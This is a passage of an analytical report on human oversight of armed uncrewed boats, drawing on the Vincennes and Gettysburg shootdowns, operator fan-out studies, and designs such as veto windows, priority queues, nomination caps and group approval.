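| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft, still code 6760 only | The supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
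| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; an officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 ft | Rogers holds fire, although he has permission |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft | Reports of a descent begin to reach Rogers; he decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 ft; hit at 8 miles and 13,500 ft | Rogers turns the key at 06:54:05; the missiles launch 17 seconds later and hit 21 seconds after that |

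Flight 655 climbed from takeoff until the missiles hit it, stayed inside its air corridor, and never sent a military code. Aegis recorded all of this correctly, and Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Rogers instead relied on his crew, who told him that an F-14 was diving towards the ship.

### How the crew came to see a diving fighter

The F-14 report began with a real transponder signal. A transponder is a radio that answers an electronic query with a code, and the ship's intelligence linked military code 1100 with Iranian F-14s. The identification supervisor saw this code on his display soon after selecting the airliner. But the display collected replies from an area that did not move with the selected aircraft. He left the airliner selected for almost 90 seconds, while the display kept collecting replies from around Bandar Abbas.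 Fogarty attributes the code to a military aircraft on the ground, and says atmospheric conditions carried its signal unusually far.

The supervisor misread the display, but its design made that mistake easy to make. Within a minute, another operator had tagged the airliner as an F-14 on the large screen in front of the captain.

The reported descent is harder to explain because Aegis recorded none. A sailor who coordinated information about tracks called out falling altitudes in the last 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers turned the key. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone who is certain of what is happening rejects or misperceives data that does not fit. This sailor had no doubt that he was watching an F-14 attack. Fogarty also offers two simpler possibilities. The sailor may have read out only the range, which was falling as the aircraft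 approached, and his listeners may have taken it for the altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers on his own display.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Clearer displays and stricter radio wording would address confusion between range and altitude, but would help less when a person has stopped accepting contrary evidence. Scenario fulfilment is a plausible explanation but not an established one, because the two medical experts arrived after the hearings had closed and were explaining a single event in hindsight.

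Track numbers may have added to the confusion. Aegis first gave the airliner the number 4474, then adopted 4131, which the nearby frigate USS Sides was using. At 06:51 the British destroyer HMS Manchester sent out 4474 as the number of a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, so anyone who asked for "4474" at that moment would have got the wrong aircraft. An operator on the Vincennes opened that track for five seconds, and it showed 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, though Aegis recorded about 385. Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared a number at the same time, and the similar speeds may be a coincidence.

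The crew's memories were no more reliable. One supervisor recalled seeing the aircraft at 7,800 feet, six miles away. According to Fogarty, that was its altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when it was falling into the sea.

### Why more people did not mean more checks

Several people had a part in approving the attack. Rogers had put his most trusted air-defence officer beside him to judge the air threat. The officer accepted the reports of a descent without looking at the console in front of him, which showed the aircraft climbing. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. Three other crew members supported the reports, but the Department of Defense could not establish that they had reached this view independently.

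Headquarters also approved the attack, on the one condition that the Vincennes warn the aircraft first. Headquarters knew only what the ship had reported and had no time to check whether the aircraft was an F-14.

The firing procedure also required actions by several people, but none of these actions tested whether the target was hostile. While Captain Rogers was deciding, a missile operator pressed the button to request a guidance radar more than 20 times, but the requests failed because another officer had not finished the authorisation. That officer kept pressing the wrong buttons and getting the message "SELECT WEAPON". He found the right one three seconds after Rogers had turned the key. The crew were struggling with the launch steps when checking the target's altitude would have been more useful. Requiring a second person to approve an attack adds little protection if that person sees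 only the first person's conclusion.

Time pressure affected what the crew paid attention to more than what they had time to check. Rogers decided about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he learned of the aircraft, though the choice became urgent only in the last minute. He spent much of that time on the gunboats, which he thought were the greater danger, and his large screen could not display altitude. Reading the altitude from a console takes only a few seconds, but an operator responsible for several things at once may fail to do it.

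### How good the evidence was

Rogers gave investigators many reasons for firing. Most of them described an airliner as well as they described a fighter:

- The aircraft did not answer. An attacker would have stayed silent, but the Airbus pilot was busy with take-off and air traffic control, and was probably not listening to the distress frequency.
- It was coming straight towards the ship. The Vincennes had moved to within a mile of the centre of the air route.
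- The ship detected no radar signals from it. An F-14 can fly with its radar off, and the Airbus's weather radar was hard to detect because its narrow beam pointed upwards during the climb.
- It had taken off from Bandar Abbas, like every other flight from that airport.

A clue points to an attack only to the extent that an attacker is more likely than an airliner to produce it. Suppose, with invented figures, that one such aircraft in 100 is an attacker, so the odds of an attack are 1 to 99. If each of these four clues is 1.5 times as likely with an attacker, together they multiply the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5, and raise the probability of an attack to about 5%. If the military code and the descent are each ten times as likely with an attacker, they multiply the odds by another 100 and raise the probability to about 84%. Two false reports could therefore outweigh everything else the captain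 knew. The calculation also assumes that the two reports were independent, but the sailor who reported the descent already believed he was watching an F-14.

Silence was particularly weak evidence of hostile intent. The Vincennes broadcast nine warnings on two frequencies, and addressed at least one of those on the military frequency to an "Iranian F-14". Even an airline pilot who heard that might not have realised that it concerned him. The Vincennes also challenged an Iranian military patrol plane, whose crew were listening, unlike the airliner's civilian crew. They replied that they were on a search mission and would stay away, and the ship did not fire at them. An armed USV that radios a fishing boat could also get no reply if the boat's crew are busy with their nets.

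The officers who reviewed Fogarty's findings disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who commanded CENTCOM, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive. He argued that without the F-14 report the aircraft would still have been an "unidentified assumed hostile", and that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

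Both views have some support. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, Rogers's air-defence officer wanted to fire. Rogers waited because the ship had detected no radar signals confirming that it was an F-14, so he was still open to contrary evidence. But until about 20 seconds before he turned the firing key, he had been receiving correct altitudes that showed the aircraft climbing, and these had not reassured him.

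If Crowe was right, much of the danger came from the label the aircraft received in its first minute. Ships had a standing instruction to label every track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", so the crew then needed proof that this one was harmless. Crist ordered the instruction corrected. The same danger could arise with an armed USV if its software treated every unidentified contact as hostile, because the operator would be looking for proof of innocence from the start.

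### The Stark and the pressure to fire sooner

An earlier mistake partly explains this. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the American frigate USS Stark in error, and the Stark did not defend itself. The United States was not a party to the Iran-Iraq War, so this too was an attack by a human on an illegitimate target.

The US Navy drew a different lesson from the attack on the Stark. According to the Department of Defense, the revised rules given to commanders emphasised that they did not have to wait to be shot at. Fogarty lists the Stark among the reasons for Rogers's decision. Intelligence reports had also prepared the crew for an attack. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas the week before, and ships had received warnings about the 4 July holiday weekend.

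A crew that needs less evidence before firing is less likely to be hit before it defends itself, as the Stark was, but more likely to shoot down an airliner. Training can reduce both errors, but at any given level of skill, reducing one increases the other. An armed USV has no crew to lose, so its firing rules should require more evidence than those of a crewed warship.

### The Gettysburg

The USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024. Earlier that year, the German frigate Hessen fired at an American drone. To avoid friendly fire, a crew has to recognise a contact that it must not shoot. This is much the same task as avoiding an attack on an illegitimate target, although friendly fire does not in itself meet this report's definition of such an attack.

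The cruiser Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The Houthi movement in Yemen had launched drones and missiles at the carrier's group that night, and the cruiser's crew mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier for anti-ship missiles. The ship fired one missile at each. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and that the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target.

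This time the equipment was faulty. The data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions had been down for about three hours that evening. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft sometimes displayed old information or failed to match it to the right track. TWZ reports that the sailors on watch did not know it was failing. The Navy later found the same software problem on other ships. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter, and a radar plane overhead was having radar trouble.

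The crew then filled the gaps in their information with what they expected. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators described the crew's assumption that both systems were working as "expectation and false belief." Observers on the cruiser also thought all friendly aircraft had already landed.

Poor coordination left few people able to correct them. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had not helped plan that day's strikes. Its captain was surprised to learn that jets from the strike had been reassigned to defend the ships against drones and missiles. The group's air defense plan had not reached every unit.

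The carrier group's lawyer was the first on its staff to notice a problem, seeing friendly symbols on what the crew had identified as a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain, one of the officers who could have halted the engagement, did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, so only a very fast order could have saved the second jet. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigators nevertheless thought the admiral in charge should have prevented the second shot.

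The table separates the main failures on the two cruisers.

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Accurate sensors, but a display that made it easy to match a signal to the wrong aircraft | Faulty data link and faulty recognition of friendly aircraft |
| Human misreading | The crew reported an F-14 and a descent that Aegis had not recorded | The crew believed that the equipment was working and that all friendly aircraft had landed |
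| Coordination | No one followed up the suggestion of a commercial aircraft | Units did not share one plan, and calls to cease fire were ignored or unheard |

The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg made opposite mistakes about their machines. Officers on the Vincennes believed each other when they should have looked at the data. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that investigators found the Gettysburg crew had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Telling operators to trust the system more would have helped the Vincennes crew but misled the Gettysburg crew. Besides guarding against automation bias, operators therefore need to know whether the equipment is working at that moment. A console could help by showing when it last received good data about a contact.

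The investigators also judged the two captains by different standards. Fogarty thought Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received and used. The Navy judged the Gettysburg captain against everything available to him and called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", a standard the Vincennes would also have failed. The first standard may be fair to a captain whose team misleads him, but the second is more useful if supervision is supposed to protect the people in the aircraft, because it covers everything the crew could have known.

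### Better displays, training and faster software

After the loss of Flight 655, Crowe proposed that the large screen show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so that the captain would not have to look from one display to another. He also proposed that, in areas with airliners, a senior officer confirm or reject important reports, especially any that changed the crew's understanding of the situation just before the captain fired. Both proposals directly address the false report that the aircraft was descending. Crist suggested a programme to measure how stress affects the crews of complex warships, with tests in simulated battles.

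Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Navy also set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. The 2024 shootdown shows that mistaken expectations can still mislead an Aegis crew, but one incident is not enough to tell whether the programme reduced such errors.

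The Gettysburg case also led to more training. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little training with the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when someone is about to make a mistake. Officials told TWZ that the Navy had started 15 training initiatives and spent over $55 million correcting Aegis. An armed USV has no one on board to speak up, so its designers would have to decide who else sees a nomination and whether that person can stop the attack.

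Faster software is another possible answer to time pressure. In 2025, the US Air Force's DASH experiments tested teams of people and machines making battle plans under time pressure. Speed and the share of usable plans are reasonable measures for that job, but they do not measure how often a team refuses to attack an illegitimate target, and a team could score well on both without ever encountering one. On the Vincennes, Aegis had the aircraft's correct altitude throughout, so slow computing was not the problem. Software that took over routine work might still have helped if it had freed an officer to check the altitude.

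A more relevant trial would recreate the Vincennes incident. Evaluators could give a team accurate sensor data, a surface battle to manage, an airliner that doesn't answer radio calls and one confident but false report from a colleague, then count how often the team fired on the airliner. They would need many different scenarios. Even if a team makes no wrongful attack in *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n* (at the usual 95% confidence level), or nearly 10% after thirty trials.

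### Attacks that people prevented

Famous accidents are a biased sample, because an attack on an airliner leads to an inquiry, while an operator who looks again and holds fire may leave no record. If crews face *N* mistaken nominations and stop a share *c* of them, the public sees only the *N*(1 − *c*) wrongful attacks that result. Two shootdowns could follow from two mistaken nominations that nobody stopped, or from 40 of which crews stopped 95%.

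The best record of restraint comes from the Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes. Its crew had locked a fire-control radar on Flight 655 and reported that their weapons were on target. Its captain noted that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet, was not heading for his ship and had sent out no hostile radar signals. He also considered how little an F-14 could do against a ship and how earlier flights had behaved. He judged it no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. Two of his sailors had taken it for a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca.

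The judgment of the Sides's captain is good evidence that a person could assess the aircraft correctly in those same minutes. His judgment was easier than Rogers's, though, because the airliner was not approaching the Sides and the Sides was not fighting gunboats. It also did not prevent the deaths. The Sides joined in warning the aircraft, but the timeline in the Department of Defense investigation shows no message telling Rogers that the other captain thought it harmless.

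The day before, the cruiser USS Halsey had shown restraint by warning away an Iranian F-14 without firing, but that was a military aircraft. The Gettysburg case is closer to a prevented mistake, because the ship also targeted a third American jet but did not fire. Neither Air Force Times nor Task & Purpose explains why it did not fire, so their reports leave unclear whether an operator recognised the error or something else interrupted the attack.

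The record can also leave out wrongful attacks. At 07:19, about 25 minutes after the missiles hit, the Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14, and headquarters passed this on as a confirmed kill. Headquarters learned only later that Flight 655 was overdue in Dubai. The Pentagon's first public account repeated several of the crew's errors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe said the aircraft was diving, outside its normal corridor and flying at more than 500 miles per hour. Fogarty's findings contradicted all three claims.

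An airline has a timetable and a passenger list, so someone soon notices a missing aircraft, but people might not connect a missing fishing boat with a report that a USV destroyed an enemy craft in the same area. To measure how well its operators perform, a navy could record every target nomination, including those the operators refuse, and later try to find out what each contact was. It would need evidence from outside the control room, since the crew of the Vincennes were still reporting a descending F-14 more than nine hours after the attack.

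## One operator supervising many craft

On the Vincennes, Captain Rogers had to divide his attention between gunboats and an aircraft. An operator in charge of a dozen armed boats may have to judge several vessels at once, each seen through a different camera in a different stretch of water. Navies still want one operator to supervise many boats, because uncrewed boats reduce staffing very little if each needs its own operator ashore. Engineers use the term "fan-out" for the number of craft that one operator can supervise effectively.

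### How many boats, and how many operators

Fletcher's *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year* (2026) reports that the US Navy went from four small USVs to hundreds during 2025. Captain Garrett Miller, whose command is bringing USVs into the fleet, announced three new USV divisions in January 2026 and said the Navy now has a career path for officers who specialise in uncrewed systems. The Navy also plans a fleet of 350 crewed ships and 150 large uncrewed vessels. According to Galdorisi's *A Concept of Operations for Achieving a Navy Fleet of 500 Ships*, Congress has been reluctant to fund USVs until the Navy explains how it would use them, and even a basic explanation had not emerged when he wrote.

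The Navy does not appear to have published a ratio of operators to craft for its armed USVs. Civilian companies are moving from one operator controlling one vessel to operators who oversee several at once (Gilissen 2026, *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*). But much of the civilian experience comes from boats that collect data, where an operator who looks away for five minutes may lose part of a survey.

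A ratio of operators to craft would mean little without a description of the work. One operator may be more than enough for 12 boats that are mapping the seabed, but the same ratio may be reckless if each boat nominates a target every few minutes.

### Neglect time, interaction time and waiting time

The usual estimate of fan-out starts with neglect time (*NT*), which is how long an operator can leave a craft alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the operator then needs to bring it back to that level. While one craft runs by itself for *NT*, the operator can attend to *NT*/*IT* others. Adding the first craft gives

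fan-out = *NT*/*IT* + 1.

If a boat can run alone for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, one operator can supervise 10/1 + 1 = 11 boats.

An operator supervising 11 boats would never get a break, because each boat needs one minute of attention in every 11-minute cycle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay below 70%, the operator could supervise at most 7 boats.

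Cummings and Mitchell also point out that a craft may need help and not get it straight away. The operator may be dealing with another craft, or may not have noticed the problem. They add this waiting time (*WT*) to the time each craft takes up:

fan-out = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

Adding 1 minute of waiting cuts the number of boats one operator can supervise by nearly half, to 10/(1 + 1) + 1 = 6.

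The correction is rough, and Cummings and Mitchell offer it as an upper limit on how many craft a person could control, not as a prediction. It counts waiting as extra work for the operator. That makes sense when the operator is looking at the wrong screen, but when craft are queuing, the operator is busy with another craft, and the formula has already counted that time. The length of the queue also depends on the number of craft, which the formula is meant to find.

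For an armed boat, a more serious difficulty is that someone has to choose the "acceptable level". In an invented example, a boat needs one minute of help with navigation every two hours, so the first formula gives 121 boats for one operator. If the same boat nominates a target every 30 minutes, and the operator takes 5 minutes to judge whether it is lawful, the formula gives 30/5 + 1 = 7. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the figure of 121, even though an operator could not properly judge the targets of more than seven boats.

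### When the demands arrive together

Both formulas use averages, which are safe to rely on only if the craft need the operator at different times. The example with 11 boats works only if each boat needs its minute of attention just as the operator finishes with the one before. If all 11 need help at once, the last waits 10 minutes.

Even with fewer boats, two or more will often need the operator at the same time. Suppose six boats each need the operator for one minute in every 11, at random and independently of each other. When one boat needs attention, the chance that at least one of the other five does too is 1 − (10/11)⁵, or about 38%.

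At sea, the craft would not need the operator's attention at independent times. A fishing fleet that leaves harbour at dawn may pass every autonomous craft in the area within a few minutes. Craft with the same software will tend to make the same mistake about the fleet, so the operator is likely to receive many wrong target nominations at once. An enemy could also send out decoys to keep the operator busy.

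Suppose that 12 boats each nominate a target at the same moment, that the operator has 60 seconds to review the nominations, and that each review takes 20 seconds. The operator can review only three. The other nine attacks lapse if the boats need approval to fire (a human in the loop), but go ahead without review if the boats fire unless the operator stops them (a human on the loop).

Suppose, as in the strait with 200 contacts, that half the nominations are wrong, and that the operator catches 70% of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one.

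| Arrangement | Nominations reviewed | Lawful attacks | Wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop, 20 seconds per review | 3 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| On the loop, 20 seconds per review | 3 | 6 | 4.95 |
| In the loop, 5 seconds per review | 12 | 6 | 4.80 |

The last row assumes that an operator who hurries through all 12 nominations catches only 20% of the wrong ones. This is a likely way for the safeguard to fail, because a commander who sees nine nominations lapse whenever the strait gets busy has a strong reason to ask for faster answers. The system would still have a human in the loop, but it would make almost as many wrongful attacks as a system that fires unless someone stops it.

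A longer deadline solves the problem if reviews are short. In the attack on a slow freighter, the operator had at least 25 minutes to spare, and 12 reviews of 20 seconds each would take four minutes. But 20 seconds is only long enough to look at a picture. If the operator also has to radio each ship, wait for a reply and check its name against a list, a review might take five minutes, and the operator could finish only five of the 12 in 25 minutes.

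### How many vehicles people have handled in tests

Most experiments on fan-out have used simulated aircraft or missiles. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compares the largest number of vehicles that one person handled effectively in several simulator studies. The table gives six of its results. The middle columns are approximate because Cummings and colleagues classified the automation themselves after the studies were done.

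| Vehicles | Navigation | Decisions about the mission | Most vehicles per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones | Operator | Operator | 1 |
| Small drones with an autopilot | Software proposes, operator approves | Operator | 2 |
| Combat drones, earlier study | Software proposes, operator approves | Software proposes, operator approves | 4 |
| Combat drones, later study | Software proposes, operator approves | Software offers options or proposes one | 5 |
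| Munitions that search an area | Software | Software proposes, operator approves or can veto | 8 |
| Tactical Tomahawk missiles | Software | Software proposes, operator approves | 12 |

The figure of 12 comes from an experiment that Cummings and Guerlain published in 2007. The Tomahawk missiles, which controllers can redirect in flight, flew and navigated by themselves, so the operators managed only the overall mission. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues add that these missiles are fast and fly one way, leaving little time or fuel for anyone to do more.

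Cummings, Bruni and colleagues link the increase from about 5 vehicles per operator to between 8 and 12 with systems that act unless the operator vetoes. But they classify the software in the Tomahawk study as choosing the route without the operator and waiting for approval of decisions about the mission, which doesn't quite support that link. A navy that wants one person to supervise more boats may therefore gain a good deal by automating the steering, without giving up approval of attacks.

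The experiment does not show that one person can supervise 12 armed USVs. Redirecting a missile means choosing among targets, and the experiment as summarised gives no sign that operators had to recognise unlawful ones. An operator at sea has to look for reasons the vessel on the screen should not be a target at all, which may take much longer than choosing between a radar station and a bridge.

Most of the studies did not measure mistakes of that kind. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, researchers generally relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable. The later combat-drone study used a numerical measure that included fuel, missed targets and delays. The study predicted the best results with two to four drones and significantly worse results beyond about five. An operator who quickly approved every nomination could do well on all three components of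 the measure.

The earlier combat-drone study, by Dunlap in 2006, is more informative because it reported attacks on things that were not targets. Dunlap tested groups of four, six and eight drones that proposed plans for the operator to accept, reject or replace. Operators fell into "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and the drones destroyed more non-targets at higher levels of automation. The final design gave each operator no more than four drones. Operators showed automation bias even though a person approved every plan, which suggests that the hurried operator in the example of 12 nominations is plausible.

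Some studies also compare approval and veto while keeping the number of vehicles the same. In experiments by Ruff and colleagues in 2002 and 2004, people controlling up to four drones performed better and understood the situation better when they had to approve the software's solutions than when they could only veto them. Cummings and Mitchell found that a veto system could improve how tasks were scheduled and carried out. These results are compatible, since speed matters in scheduling. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues consider veto systems potentially dangerous in military command, because the situations are so uncertain and operators are more likely to go along with the machine.

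### Problems the operator has not noticed

Cummings and Mitchell's 2008 experiment shows where the waiting time comes from. Twelve people, nine of them military officers or officer trainees, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. They received 90 to 120 minutes of training and then did two half-hour sessions, with 7 unexpected changes of plan in one and 13 in the other. Each person used one of four versions of the display:

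- a table of times and tasks
- the same information as a coloured timeline
- the timeline with warnings of busy periods and advice on how to avoid them
- the timeline with software that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds

Drones waited mainly because the operator had not realised that they needed anything. They waited an average of 264 seconds for this reason, and 35 seconds because the operator was busy with another drone. Failure to notice accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Operators forgot to fire at a target and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a dangerous area without trying to turn it.

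Including these waits reduced the predicted fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display, with the smallest reduction for the version with the veto. So software that fires by itself frees some of the operator's time, but the operator still missed things that needed attention. If an operator misses a notice that a boat will fire in 30 seconds, the attack goes ahead.

Operators using the version with warnings and advice did worst in the harder session. They became so absorbed in tidying the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Designers of a console for armed boats might well add a similar tool, since it seems obviously helpful to a busy operator.

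Only three people used each display, so the percentages could easily change in a larger trial. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying specific results to other tasks. They recorded how long the drones waited, but their article does not report how often anyone in the veto group stopped a mistaken shot.

### One commander and a hundred robots

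The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used much larger numbers of vehicles in OFFSET, a programme that sent swarms of small drones and ground robots into mock towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

Researchers studied the final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. It involved up to 139 drones and 44 ground robots, plus as many as 100 simulated vehicles. One commander at a time directed the swarm through a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm used these to estimate workload every five seconds. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (about 3.1%) were above the overload threshold.

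Like average fan-out, this average obscures the worst periods. On the day important visitors came, the commander tried to get 91 vehicles moving at once and keep as many as possible in action. In the first 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates showed overload. The longest continuous period of overload came just afterwards and lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries. In that time, three consecutive 60-second veto windows could have expired on an armed system.

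Peak workload may have been higher than Adams and colleagues estimated. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so they could not measure visual workload and used an average from a model instead. Judging a target involves a lot of close study of images, and their estimates could not show when the commander had too much to look at. Both commanders had also helped build the system and used it for several hours a week, so a newly trained sailor would probably find the work harder.

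The field trial had reasonable limits, and its result is still impressive for what it tested. The commander could start a plan with eight tasks, each of which sent out several vehicles, and software chose the routes. Adams compared this to American football, where a quarterback picks a "play" and makes small adjustments. She says in engineers.scot's *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024) that "a single human can't" drive each vehicle when there are so many.

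Judging targets does not simplify in the same way. In OFFSET, printed codes on walls and boxes stood for hostile people, non-combatants and other things the robots might find, and a robot looked up the meaning of each code it read. Nobody had to decide whether someone was a fighter, because the codes were always present and accurate. Judging targets would be as easy for a navy only if every fishing boat carried a code that no enemy could copy.

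In another OFFSET project, described in *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), a user gestures on a touchscreen to show where a group of rovers should spread out, and the rovers arrange themselves to match. The gesture takes no longer for 100 rovers than for 10, because it hardly matters which rover ends up where. By contrast, an operator who needs to know which of 100 fishing boats is carrying mines has to check them one at a time.

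The phrase "one human" also leaves out the people who helped. At Fort Campbell, others watched for safety hazards and changed batteries, and an experimenter passed on radio messages. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team that divided the human work into five roles. Its commander planned the mission but did not directly command the swarm. A fair ratio of people to armed boats would count everyone the operator depends on during an attack.

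### More operators, better queues and a cap

The table applies some proposed remedies to the human-on-the-loop system with 12 nominations in one minute. It uses the same invented figures as before, so six nominations are wrong and the operator catches 70% of the wrong ones they review.

| Change | Nominations reviewed | Lawful attacks | Wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | 4.95 |
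| Four operators | 12 | 6 | 1.80 |
| A queue that puts every wrong nomination first | 3 | 6 | 3.90 |
| No more than three nominations at once | 3 | 1.5 | 0.45 |

Four operators can give every nomination its 20 seconds, but most of them will have nothing to do for hours, which makes it hard to stay alert. The navy also loses much of the saving in personnel that made uncrewed boats attractive.

Operators can review more nominations if they share the work. Suppose two operators have six boats each, and all six of one operator's boats meet a fishing fleet and each nominate a target. That operator can review only three nominations in a minute, while the other sits idle. With a shared queue, they could review all six. The helper would know less about the area, though, and would suddenly have more to follow.

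Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, offer some evidence about sudden changes in swarm size. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour. When the number of drones rose or fell by two or four from one clip to the next, accuracy showed no clear pattern. When the number jumped by eight or more, accuracy was lower than when the swarm stayed the same size. Several people described feeling panicked or thrown off.

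The participants were members of the public watching coloured dots online, which is very different from judging a ship. Still, the result is a reason for caution about plans for one operator to take over all of a colleague's boats when a console fails. Handing the boats over two at a time might be safer, if time allows.

Another way to share the work is to give each operator an area. Someone who has watched the same strait all day knows which ferry is due and where the fishing boats usually go, and can judge a contact faster. But craft in one area also tend to meet the same traffic at the same time, which adds to the operator's workload when it is already heavy. A navy could keep the local expert and let a colleague take over the less urgent craft at those times.

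Software can also group the nominations by vessel. If four boats have nominated the same trawler, the operator needs to judge it only once, but the decision has to apply to all four boats. Otherwise the trawler is safe only if all four nominations are refused, possibly by different people. If each review catches the mistake with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the chance of four refusals is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Adding boats would then make the trawler less safe, even if people reviewed each nomination as carefully as before.

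A priority queue decides which nominations the operator sees first. Sorting by deadline is simple, but the operator may spend the whole minute on attacks against obvious warships while a doubtful one goes ahead. With a human on the loop, a better queue would start with the nominations most likely to be wrong and those that could kill the most civilians. Even a perfect order leaves 3.90 wrongful attacks in the example, because the operator still has time for only three reviews. A real queue would do worse, because it would probably rely on the software's confidence scores, and a ferry misclassified as a landing ship with high confidence would go to the bottom.

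The cap has the strongest effect. If the system may have only three nominations open at a time, the other nine boats must hold fire until the operator has dealt with one. The cap is generally the length of the veto window divided by the time a proper review takes, rounded down, which here gives 60/20 = 3. A new place should open only when the operator answers, not when a nomination expires. Otherwise, if the operator fainted, three attacks would go ahead every minute.

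A cap also delays lawful attacks, and an enemy who knows about it could fill the three places with decoys while a real missile boat approaches. Navies would therefore be right to exempt last-second defence of a crewed ship, but boats hunting for targets need an exemption less. The cap has to cover the whole group of boats, which works only if each boat has a count of the others' open nominations.

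### Approving a group as one decision

An operator can answer 12 target nominations fastest by deciding on them all together. A console could show the 12 vessels on a map with a single button to approve all the attacks. If the operator spends 20 seconds on the group, that averages less than two seconds per vessel.

Approving a group of targets is correct only if every nomination in it is correct. Suppose a group has 12 nominations, each is right with probability 0.95, and the errors are independent. That accuracy is far better than in the strait with 200 contacts, but the chance that all 12 are right is only 0.95¹², or about 54%, so nearly half of such groups would contain at least one illegitimate target. If the errors share a cause, such as haze over a fishing fleet, fewer groups will contain a mistake, but those that do may consist mostly of fishing boats.

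Sending several boats against one target is much less of a problem. The three Corsairs at Bandar Abbas attacked a single docked submarine, and someone who had judged that target properly would not have needed to judge it again for each boat. (They would need to consider whether three explosions could harm more people nearby than one.)

An operator can also reasonably make one decision for several targets if the same fact makes all of them lawful. In Schmitt and Goddard's example of an enemy convoy far from land, an operator who has established which ships belong to the convoy has most of the information needed to judge whether they are lawful targets. Twelve fast boats near a harbour may have nothing in common except their size and speed, so the operator has to check each one.

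How the console defines the group also matters. The OFFSET commander could choose vehicles by name, choose every vehicle with a certain label, or leave the choice to the software. All three methods are harmless when the group consists of the commander's own robots. But if an operator approves attacks on "all contacts labelled hostile", and the software gives a ferry that label a minute later, the approval would cover the ferry too. A safer console would list the individual vessels, let the operator remove doubtful ones, and prevent any from being added after approval.

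## Lost communications and weapons that cannot be recalled

An operator who removes a ferry from the approved target list protects it only if the change reaches the autonomous boats. Radio links at sea can fail, and many weapons cannot receive new orders after launch. In either case, the operator may know that an attack is wrong but be unable to stop it.

### Why links fail at sea

Radio signals that can carry video travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth soon blocks them. The horizon formula gives a limit of about 23 km between an antenna 2 metres up on a USV and one 25 metres up on a ship, though radio reaches slightly farther. An aircraft at 3,000 metres could maintain contact with the USV from about 200 km, if the navy can keep one there. Farther out, the USV needs a satellite or a chain of relays.

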